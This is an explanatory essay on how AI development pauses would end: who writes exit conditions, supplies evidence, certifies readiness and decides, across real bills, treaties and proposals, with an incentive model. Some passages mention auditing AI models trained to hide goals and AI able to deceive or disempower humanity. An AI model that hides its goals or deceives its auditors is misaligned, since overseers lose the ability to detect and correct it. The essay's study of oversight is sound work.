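# Who decides that an AI pause can end, and the incentives of the bodies paid to prepare for it

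## What ends an AI pause, and the jobs involved

An AI pause is a halt or cap on the development of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. A government can impose one by law, several governments can agree on one by treaty, or a company can adopt one voluntarily. The idea became widely known in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare.

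Proposals for a pause differ in what they limit. Many cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes such a cap and points out that AI would still improve under it, since better data and algorithms also make models stronger. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 proposal that borrows from the old Iran nuclear deal, instead describes limits on capability, which would either hold each company at its current level or let the others catch up to the leader's current level. Companies have also set their own conditions for pausing. Anthropic, which develops Claude, originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's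 RSP v3.0*, it substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026, mainly on the ground that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does.

### Dates and conditions

A pause can end on a date or on a condition. A date is easy to check, but few people defend it. Scott Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought*, on Astral Codex Ten, that when people worried about AI held a debate on pausing in 2023, the organisers could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause. Chips keep getting faster during the six months, so AI may afterwards advance in one jump instead of in steps, and countries that did not pause will have gained ground. Finke adds that developers who feel sure of the end date can spend the pause preparing to speed up.

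Most proposals therefore set a condition for ending the pause. The campaign group PauseAI, in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, asks for an indefinite pause, until there is a broad technical and democratic consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, would lift a worldwide halt once humanity has "justified confidence" that further development will not cause a catastrophe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit long pessimistic about AI safety, and expect reaching that confidence to take years or decades. A few people would ban certain levels of capability permanently, so they need no such condition. But a broad ban gives up the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, and Finke thinks this is why most drafters plan for the pause to end.

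An exit condition is whatever must be true before anyone lifts or relaxes the pause. Finke expects a series of steps, each raising the cap a little when some condition holds. Existing treaties offer little to copy. Finke reviewed eight arms-control and environmental regimes, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a country that wants to leave before the goal is reached. Hahn argued in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* (2026) that a pause without exit criteria is "merely a deferral". Hahn also asked who would do the verifying, which Anthropic itself had said a credible pause must settle.

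### Five jobs

Verifying is only part of it. Ending a conditional pause takes five jobs, and a different body could hold each.

One job is to do the research and build the defences that would make resuming safe. Finke calls this preparedness. It includes alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside them) and society's capacity to withstand AI-assisted cyberattacks and economic upheaval. A preparation body is any organisation paid to do this work during a pause.

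Someone must also write the exit conditions, which means defining "safe enough" so that another person can check it. "No serious AI incident for a year" is easy to check, but an inspector would learn little from it about systems much stronger than those already in use. "Alignment works" addresses the central danger, but honest experts could disagree for years about whether it is true. Finke treats this as a general trade-off between accuracy and verifiability, and would give accuracy more weight.

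Producing the evidence is a job of its own, and whoever picks the test has a good deal of influence over the result, because the same system can pass one test and fail another. Finke describes an AI system with safeguards that testers attacked for 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers then opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

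The certifier reviews the evidence and issues a finding of readiness, a formal statement of whether the evidence meets the exit condition. A certifier doesn't have to build anything. Carlsmith observes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but makes none. A regulator could similarly approve or refuse a company's safety case, a written argument that its next step is safe. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this is feasible within one country but much harder between rivals, who would expect any joint body to leak their technical secrets.

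Finally, somebody decides whether to resume. The finding of readiness concerns facts, but the decision can also depend on things outside the exit condition. Carlsmith notes that the safety standard worth insisting on may change if unapproved projects elsewhere are catching up. Governments may also be more or less cautious than their experts, and Finke expects them to hesitate to join an agreement that lets an expert council overrule them.

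In an invented case, a country's legislature caps the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, and plans for a pause of five years. It creates a Preparation Agency with 1,500 staff and a budget of $2 billion, which legislators vote on every year. The agency pays for safety research and does some itself. It also writes the two exit conditions. Hired attackers must fail to get weapons instructions out of a test system over a set number of hours, and the agency's auditing methods must catch at least nine out of ten AI models that researchers have trained to hide a goal. The agency runs both tests, its director signs the finding of readiness, and the legislature votes on whether to raise the cap. The agency therefore does four of the five jobs. The law also lacks a default rule, which would set what happens to the pause if nobody has reached a decision by the end of year five.

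### Two errors

Suppose the agency's methods become good enough at the end of year three, though nobody can be certain of it at the time. If the legislature lifts the cap at the end of year two, that is a premature release, because the pause ends before the exit condition is met. If it waits until the end of year five, the last two years are needless delay, because the condition has already been met. Whether either error has occurred depends on how good the methods actually are, regardless of what the director signs. Raising the pass mark from nine models in ten to ten in ten makes premature release less likely but needless delay more likely, and only better evidence makes both less likely.

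People who fear premature release more start with the harm it could do. Barnett and Scher think that if AI far beyond human ability is built in the near term, humanity will by default lose control and probably die out, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky worries about a pause that stops large training runs while chips and algorithms keep improving. If it then ends on protections that look good but are not good enough, progress might be much faster than if nobody had paused, and the result could be worse than no pause. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of over-regulating minuscule beside those of under-regulating.

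Needless delay also leads to deaths if advanced AI would have prevented them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls losing a father to a disease that became curable a few years later, and argues for slowing down without stopping. AI might also reduce other dangers. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, and the chance of extinction or steep decline over the next century without AI at more than 50 percent, most likely from engineered pandemics. These are one person's guesses, and Alexander still thought that short, careful pauses could do a lot of good.

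A long pause may also give projects that violate it time to catch up. Carlsmith works from an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a violator with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years if the leader made no progress. Carlsmith says progress would probably slow during a pause, but ending a pause too late is still not necessarily safer than ending it too early.

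The sharpest disagreement is over whether a pause would ever end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed to temporary bans that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Nora Belrose predicted that lifting an AI pause would become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. PauseAI accepts that a pause could go on too long and proposes saying clearly in advance when development should resume. Grace finds it hard to believe that development would never restart, because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable.

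David Manheim, who took part in that debate, came away thinking that most of the differences were about predictions rather than values. That seems right, and the prediction of how quickly the danger falls during a pause matters more than it may first appear. By Carlsmith's rough calculation, about 0.75 percent of people die each year, and civilisation may face a yearly risk of about 0.1 percent of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence (AI well beyond the best humans) would eliminate both, another year of pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on which of the two losses one counts. A year of research that cuts that risk from 10 percent to 8 is therefore worth the wait, but one that cuts it from 1 percent to 0.95 is not, whichever loss one counts.

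Carlsmith is answering a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom counts only people now alive, assumes a higher death rate, and concludes that a pause of a few years is about the longest that could be worthwhile. Carlsmith gives weight to future generations and would often wait longer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks getting the risk very small takes many years of slowdown. None of them has a measured rate of safety progress to support their view.

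The calculation also matters for how people write exit conditions. PauseAI would let development resume when provably safe AI becomes possible. If research reduced the risk to a fraction of a percent and then stalled short of proof, this condition would keep the pause in place long after waiting had stopped being worthwhile. An honest certifier could not fix this, because the fault would lie in the condition itself.

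### Principals and agents

The legislature in the invented case relies on the agency to know things that legislators cannot find out for themselves, and the agency has interests of its own. Economists call the legislature the principal and the agency its agent. A homeowner is in the same position as the legislature when a roofer says the whole roof needs replacing. The homeowner cannot judge a roof and must decide whether to believe the roofer.

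The legislature has a problem when the agency's staff know things it doesn't and also have different interests. If the agency reports at the end of year two that its audits catch only six models in ten, legislators cannot tell whether the problem is hard or the laboratory is badly run. The staff's interests can differ from the legislature's even if they are honest, because they have salaries and reputations, and they may sincerely be more or less cautious about AI than the voters are. Both conditions are necessary, since the legislature could correct for the staff's interests if it could see everything they see, and their private knowledge would do it no harm if they wanted exactly what it wants.

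A principal can pay an agent for effort or for results. Effort is easier to observe, in hours worked or chips in use, but paying for it guarantees only activity. Paying for results ties the money to what the principal wants, but a good team with a hard problem may earn nothing through bad luck, and somebody has to measure the result in a way the agent cannot manipulate.

The gap between the two can be very wide in AI safety, because nobody knows how much a month of research reduces the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds an economic model around that unknown. In its main scenario, safety research must cut the monthly risk of catastrophe by a factor of about 57 to stay under a regulator's ceiling. This takes at least 17.2 months with all of a laboratory's computing power on safety, at a research productivity that Gan fits to the judgements of the AI Futures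 Project, a forecasting group. If research is half as productive, the same 17.2 months of work cut the risk in the model by a factor of only about 7.5. An inspector counting chips would see no difference between the two cases. A regulator enforcing a ceiling on the risk itself could distinguish them, but would need outside assessors to estimate the risk, which is much harder than counting chips.

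The hypothetical legislature pays $2 billion a year for research, regardless of the results. It learns about those results from tests that the agency designs and runs.

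## Who would decide under existing pause proposals

The Preparation Agency is invented, but campaigners, researchers and legislators have drafted real pause proposals. These tend to define what AI developers would have to stop doing much more precisely than they define the five jobs involved in ending a pause or the default rule.

### Exit conditions with no judge

The best-known exit condition comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, a petition that the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Its signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and keep control of the result, and "strong public buy-in". The statement is one sentence long and was not offered as a draft law, so it understandably has no administrative scheme. Anyone applying it would have to decide which scientists count toward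 the consensus, and whether a poll or an election shows buy-in.

Which scientists are consulted could determine the answer. Many AI researchers work for companies that would profit from resuming, and by the end of a long pause many safety researchers would owe their jobs to it. Finke suggests starting with a survey of experts in the United States and China about the main risks and the most promising remedies. Finke expects that a survey now would produce contradictory answers and no clear majority.

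In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how quickly AI has begun to improve AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. They think the world should have the option of slowing down or pausing so that alignment research and society can catch up. They write that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", details that were still missing.

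They answer none of the three. Anthropic expects it would pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and it promised discussions with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies. Hahn's criticism that a pause without exit criteria only defers the problem therefore stands, although Favaro and Clark presented their essay as the start of the work.

They discuss verification in more detail, but only verification of compliance. Developers would need to check that their rivals had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. Favaro and Clark mention the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors confirmed the destruction of missiles. Similar inspectors could establish whether a pause is holding, but whether alignment research has caught up is a separate question. A perfectly verified pause could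 last ten years without anyone being responsible for answering it.

Some of the evidence on whether it is safe to end a pause might come from AI itself. Anthropic had agents running on Claude work on the safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. But if research during a pause looks like this, a company waiting to resume may also own the best tool for showing that resuming is safe.

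### Developers judging themselves

Under a voluntary promise to pause, a company can hold all five jobs. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, September 2026) lists several such promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development that went beyond what they could operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. The company can usually choose the tests, run them and decide when its safeguards are good enough to continue. It can also rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objects that no other industry works on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

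Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a collective version in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would then study the capability, put safety precautions in place, and resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

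Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organize a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily, with only public pressure behind it, or agree among themselves to pause under set conditions. Several developers could submit to a single auditor, which would keep them from choosing a lenient one. Or the law could require both testing and pausing.

A failed test is the clear trigger for a pause in all four versions. Ending a pause is harder, because a model that can help design a virus will often still be able to do so when the pause ends. Instead, the improvement will be in the safeguards around it, and judging those takes a different test from the one the model failed. Without an auditor or a regulator, the developers would have to judge their own safeguards and one another's. Alaga and Schuett consider antitrust law a particular obstacle, because the developers would be competitors agreeing to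 hold back their work.

### Two bills in Congress

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, sponsored two bills in 2026 that would have the US government decide when a pause ends. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It would limit frontier AI only indirectly, since companies could keep training models in their existing data centres. The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions, and one of those laws would have to end it expressly.

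The laws would have to require the government to approve AI products before release, to ensure among other things that they did not threaten "the future of humanity". They would also have to prevent job losses from AI and share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills or worsen climate change, and they would have to create union jobs. Affected communities could reject them.

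Congress would write these conditions, judge whether a law met them, and decide whether to end the moratorium. Its vote would be the only finding of readiness. The conditions would not bind legislators much, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

Under the bill, the moratorium would continue by default. Ending it would require both chambers to pass a new law and the president to sign it, or Congress to override a veto. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually block a bill, so a minority could keep the moratorium going long after most legislators wanted it to end.

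The U.S. Senate bill relies on the Secretary of Energy for evidence. The secretary would report every quarter on each data centre's water and energy use, noise, emissions, wages and jobs, and could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. The reports would not have to cover AI safety, although it is one of the bill's conditions for ending the pause. The Secretary of Commerce comes closest to being a certifier, because he or she would have to ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. That would require comparing foreign laws with the bill's conditions, but no official would have to assess American laws in the same way.

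The Associated Press report *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (PBS, 2026) called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. It was still in committee in August, according to *S. 4214 (119th) Congressional Activities* on the bill tracker PolicySoup.

In September Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban would cover AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause would cover other systems that take 10²⁵ or more computing operations to train. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

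The pause would therefore end once a working regulator existed, even if alignment research had made no progress. The department would still decide, for each application, what counts as safe enough. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Stan adds that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

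The department would have a good deal of control over when the pause ends, because it would write the rules that must be completed first. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, names nobody who would declare that the condition had been met, and the board of AI experts it provides for would only advise. Without a judge, the "fully staffed" requirement would be open to dispute, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies. The department could prolong the pause by pointing to its empty posts, while a president who wanted the pause over could have the department issue a minimal set of rules and call it complete.

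The department has an advantage over the invented Preparation Agency in that its staff would have little reason to fear for their budget if the pause ended. They would have more work after the pause than during it, because companies would then start applying for charters and approvals.

Even after the pause ended, many frontier systems would stay illegal if the department strictly applied a further ban in the bill. Roll Call describes this ban as covering systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

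This bill, too, is unlikely to pass soon in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

### An agency or a council for the world

Campaigners for a worldwide pause need a decision-maker that rival governments will accept. PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty among all UN members and an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would approve large training runs and model releases, and hold periodic meetings on progress in safety research. It could allow training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if their safety "can be guaranteed".

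Such a pause would have no single end date. The agency would grant exceptions one training run at a time, so it would be both certifier and decision-maker. The IAEA inspects nuclear material and reports what it finds, but it has no comparable power, since national regulators license the reactors.

PauseAI says explicitly that nobody should ever train such systems if the alignment problem turns out to be unsolvable. Independent testers would look for dangerous capabilities before a model's release, but PauseAI warns against relying entirely on these tests, and it doesn't assign anyone to produce the guarantee needed before training begins. It also wants strong democratic control of any superintelligence but doesn't name a body to confirm that such control exists.

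The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a more detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence could work. The agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level in the Sanders–Casar bill, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The halt would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

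An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because fewer parties can change the agreement faster. A technical body with expertise in locating chips and checking their use would coordinate the restrictions and verification. The conditions that Scher and colleagues set for ending the halt include strong controls on misuse, a single, globally monitored AI project, and, as Finke quotes them, an "established consensus about the efficacy" of methods for aligning superintelligence. The technical body could help with the controls on misuse, but it would have no special expertise in judging whether alignment methods work.

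The Executive Council could also relax the halt without any finding, because it could change the training limits while the agreement is in force. The American and Chinese governments would then decide whether their own countries' companies may resume. Each would have reason to fear that the other would gain more, so they might agree to relax the limits too rarely. But if both faced the same pressure from industry, they might agree too readily.

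AI keeps improving even under a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into AI algorithms to slow this down, but if some of that research continued anyway, the council would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain the halt. A deadlocked council could not do this, so the halt would gradually end.

### What earlier treaties offer

The eight treaty regimes Finke surveyed have no criteria for declaring their work done, but they have time limits or rules for leaving. The START treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arsenals ran for 15 years and could be extended for five more. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any party end it for everyone after about 14 years by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so.

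Other treaties let a country decide by itself to leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allow withdrawal when "extraordinary events" threaten a country's supreme interests, and the Biological Weapons Convention has a similar clause. The United States left the missile treaty in 2002 to build defences against attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other members still do not accept that it has left. The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months' notice and keeps a country bound while it is at war. Under the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties, a country must wait three or four years after joining before it can start to leave.

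This record is limited evidence about AI because most of these treaties have permanent aims. The Biological Weapons Convention did not need a test of readiness, since none of its signatories were waiting for biological weapons to become safe. A conditional AI pause is meant to be temporary, so its drafters need such a test.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty with no exit clause can end it at any time if all of them consent, but one party generally cannot leave alone. There is an exception for a fundamental change that nobody foresaw, which Finke thinks might apply if a country outside the agreement were about to overtake those inside. Otherwise, if a worldwide pause had no exit clause, any member could prolong it by withholding consent.

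### Grading the possible conditions

Finke assumes an agreement among China and the NATO countries, and compares seven ways of deciding when to relax a pause. The comparison uses four standards, ranked from most to least important. The first is accuracy, which means that the condition for relaxing the pause tracks the real level of risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. The second is preservation of sovereignty, which means that governments keep enough freedom to be willing to join. The third is verifiability, which means that everyone can tell whether the condition holds. The fourth is precedent, which means that similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

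| Condition for relaxing the pause | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
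| Conditions to be written later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

These grades are one person's judgements, and some are debatable. Progress in preparedness is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy. Its medium grade for verifiability looks generous, since Finke also says that how best to determine such progress is an open problem. The absence of AI-related incidents gets a medium grade for accuracy, although Finke considers it weak evidence.

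Each condition also gives somebody power. With a time limit and a vote on renewal, lobbyists would know when to apply pressure. If an incident can block relaxation, someone who wants the pause to continue could cause one. If the pause ends only when a particular country has joined a global project, that country can prolong the pause by not joining. Finke raises all three possibilities.

A condition based on preparedness gives power to the experts who assess it. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the risk of human extinction over, say, 25 years of unrestricted development. They could instead set a list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and ask the council only whether someone had solved them. The list would leave the council less discretion, but the people writing it would then have to make the hardest judgement, which is deciding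 in advance which solutions would make AI safe.

### A new organisation to write the conditions

Finke recommends putting off that judgement. The agreement would last five years, during which the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. All the parties would need to approve them, which Finke thinks would keep them from being too lax or too strict. If unanimity seemed out of reach, the agreement could let a chosen group of parties approve them for everyone. The organisation would then determine whether the conditions were met.

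Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its members committed mainly to research, then agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion. The restrictions would come first and the conditions for lifting them later, once the signatories had seen how the pause affected safety research.

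If the parties could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. An extension needs their agreement, so a complete deadlock would presumably end the pause, whereas in most of the other plans it would prolong it. Finke's rule protects against a pause that lasts for decades because nobody can define success. But it also gives any government that wants to resume a strong bargaining position, because it can reject every proposal and wait. Once the parties had accepted some conditions, the pause could still continue indefinitely, since Finke sets no date by which the organisation must find them met.

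A country could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a case where a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match its leading members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began could resume in time to stay ahead. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. A country that withdrew would be deciding to resume without any finding of readiness, and the leading country would always have that option.

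Finke considers how outsiders might manipulate the conditions. Companies would work to satisfy them regardless of their purpose, and others might try to keep the agreement in force after AI had become safe. The new organisation would also have interests, which would probably change over time. In the first five years, its survival would depend on proposing something the parties would sign. That favours conditions vague enough for each government to interpret in its own way, and gives the organisation a reason to please whichever government is most willing to walk away.

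Once the conditions were set, the organisation would judge progress against standards it had drafted itself. Each rise in the cap would need another assessment, so an early finding of readiness would not threaten the organisation and might help it by showing that the system worked. The last such finding could leave it without a purpose, so it would be most tempted to hold out for more evidence near the end. But a leading country that disliked a negative finding could threaten to leave within four months. Which pressure would win depends largely on who appoints the organisation's leaders and who funds it, and Finke's recommendation leaves both open.

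It is also unclear whether the organisation would do its own safety research. Finke thinks writing good conditions is hard enough to justify a coordinated research effort. If the organisation ran that effort, it would do preparation as well as certification, and would have almost as many jobs as the invented agency.

### The jobs side by side

In the table below, "blank" means that the proposal, or its sponsors' summary, assigns the job to no one. An asterisk marks an entry inferred from the rest of the proposal.

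| Proposal | Writes the exit conditions | Supplies the evidence | Certifies | Decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Its drafters, in one sentence | Blank | Blank | Blank | Prohibition stays |
| Anthropic's June 2026 essay | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Coordinated pausing, voluntary or by agreement | Developers* | Developers* | Developers* | Developers* | Pause stays* |
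| Coordinated pausing, single auditor | Developers* | Auditor | Auditor* | Developers* | Pause stays* |
| Coordinated pausing, by law | Government* | Developers | Government* | Government* | Pause stays* |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Congress | Secretary of Energy, but not on AI safety | Congress, by voting | Congress | Moratorium stays |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (temporary pause) | Congress, with rules from the new department | Blank | Blank | Blank | Pause stays* |
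| PauseAI | The treaty | Independent testers before release; blank before training | International agency | International agency | Pause stays, perhaps for ever |
| Scher and colleagues | The drafters, in outline | Technical body, on compliance | Executive Council* | Executive Council | Halt stays*, but a fixed cap loosens |
| Finke | New organisation, with the parties' consent | Blank | New organisation | Cap rises on the organisation's finding* | Ends after five years if the parties agree on nothing*; blank if agreed conditions are never met |

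## When the body that prepares also judges

Under Finke's plan or a voluntary pause, the body that prepares could also judge readiness. The argument against combining the two jobs is that the body's verdict will tend to favour its own interests if the body has a stake in the result, outsiders cannot easily check the verdict, and the criteria leave room for judgement.

### How well the premises hold

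The invented Preparation Agency clearly has a stake in prolonging the pause, because legislators may ask why they should keep paying for it once its director signs the finding of readiness. A body designed differently could have the opposite stake. The department in the Sanders–Casar bill would gain from an end to the pause, and an agency whose scientists hope for jobs at AI companies might hurry to finish. Theories of budget-seeking predict that an agency will prolong its work, while theories of capture predict that it will give in to industry. Almost any such body will have a stake, but whether it favors a longer or shorter pause depends on who pays it and what happens to it afterwards.

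Outsiders might be able to check the agency's verdict at little cost if they only have to repeat the final test, but repeating several years of research would cost about as much as the research did. To check the agency's audits for hidden goals, an outside group could plant such goals in ten new models, hand the models over without saying what was in them, and count how many of the goals the audits found. The outsiders would most need access to the audit methods, which the agency controls. This test wouldn't show whether the methods catch a goal that nobody planted, but outsiders are at less of a disadvantage on that question because the agency doesn't know the answer either.

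Even a numerical criterion can leave room for discretion. Someone has to choose the ten models, how long the auditors get, and whether a vague suspicion counts as a catch. Legislators could fix all of this in advance, but then the director would have to certify a meaningless result if, for example, the methods succeeded only because all ten models hid their goals in the same way. Discretion would let an honest director refuse to sign, but it would also let a biased one explain away the results of a sound test.

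Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. They show that the combined body would benefit from a slanted verdict and that the slant might go unnoticed, but not that anyone would give such a verdict. Defenders of the combined body have two replies.

Professional norms can restrain people who both prepare for the end of a pause and judge whether it can end. Scientists value their standing with other scientists, and an engineer who signs off on a bridge that falls down may never work again. Norms work best when errors are discovered and can be traced to the person who signed off. That might happen with a premature release, but almost never with needless delay, because nobody sees the earlier, safe restart that didn't happen. Norms therefore probably do less to restrain an agency that wants to keep preparing than one that wants to finish. They also prevent lies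 better than they prevent bias. A researcher who picks the harder of two defensible tests has broken no rule, and may not know why the harder one seemed right.

The other reply is that only the people doing the work know enough to judge it. This has considerable merit, because they know which experiments failed and which results they could never repeat, and an outsider reading the final report does not. A separate certifier's staff may also fall behind after a few years away from research. But this is a reason for the researchers to supply the evidence, not for them to issue the finding as well. Carlsmith's example of aircraft certification shows that different bodies can do the two jobs. If nobody outside could follow the evidence, the legislature couldn't either, and would be voting on trust.

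### How a private interest moves the threshold

We can use a small model to work out how much the body's interest matters. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that readiness is real. Let c_r be the body's own loss if it certifies when readiness is not real (premature release), and c_d its loss if it holds back when readiness is real (needless delay). Let b be its private gain from a continued pause, such as another year's budget. A negative b means that the body gains from resuming.

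If the body certifies, its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_r. If it holds back, its expected cost is p × c_d, minus the gain b, which it collects whether or not readiness is real. It therefore certifies when

(1 − p) × c_r < p × c_d − b

which rearranges to

p > (c_r + b) / (c_r + c_d).

The table uses c_r = 9 and c_d = 1. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such costs for a real body.

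| Private gain from a continued pause (b) | The body certifies when p is above |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.00, so never |

With no private interest, the body wants to be 90 percent sure that the pause has become pointless before ending it. A private gain of only 0.5 halves the doubt it will tolerate, from 10 percent to 5. Once b equals c_d, no evidence is enough, because even if the body is certain that the pause has become pointless, it loses no more from another year than it gains. This could easily happen in practice. If hardly anyone notices needless delay, c_d is close to zero for the body, however much the delay harms everyone else, and a very small budget is enough to keep the pause going forever.

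In the other direction, b would have to fall to −9 before the body certified regardless of the evidence. This makes the body look much harder to rush into certifying than to stop from certifying, but only because in the example it bears the full cost of a premature release. A company might bear only a third of that cost, so that c_r was 3 while c_d was still 1. With no private gain, its threshold would then be 0.75, compared with 0.9 for a body that bore the whole cost. With a b of −2, the company's threshold would fall to 0.25.

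The model treats p as an honest estimate, but a body that wants a particular answer can also choose the tests that produce p, or stop testing once it likes the result. Bias in the threshold, however, changes the verdict only when p falls between the biased and unbiased thresholds. When b is 0.5, that range is 0.90 to 0.95, so a body that is 99 percent sure will certify with or without the bias.

Legislators who know roughly what a body wants can also interpret its verdicts better. A finding of readiness from an agency with a b of 0.5 means that p is above 0.95, which is stronger evidence than the same finding from a neutral body. The agency's refusals are weaker evidence than a neutral body's. A company that gains from resuming provides stronger evidence when it decides to stop.

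### The nuclear weapons laboratories

The United States has had a conditional pause on nuclear explosions since its last test in 1992. The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories are responsible for the nuclear explosives in its warheads, and Sandia for most of the other parts. Congress pays the three laboratories to maintain the warheads without tests, using supercomputers, giant lasers, and experiments on plutonium that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The agency that oversees them spent about $19 billion on weapons work in 2024. The same laboratories assess every year whether tests have become necessary.

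Unlike an AI pause, which is meant to end when the preparation succeeds, the test moratorium would end if the preparation failed. The laboratory directors therefore keep the moratorium going by finding that their own work is good enough. If they reported that a test was necessary, they would in effect be admitting that three decades of expensive substitutes for testing had not worked. In the model, this means that b is positive.

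For the assessment, laboratory staff take apart a sample of each type of warhead, compare what they find with records from more than 1,000 past tests, and simulate the explosion. They express their confidence as a ratio of the margin by which a component's performance exceeds the minimum it needs to work to their uncertainty about the performance and the minimum. A ratio comfortably above one is reassuring, but the laboratories estimate the uncertainty themselves, so this numerical standard also leaves them discretion.

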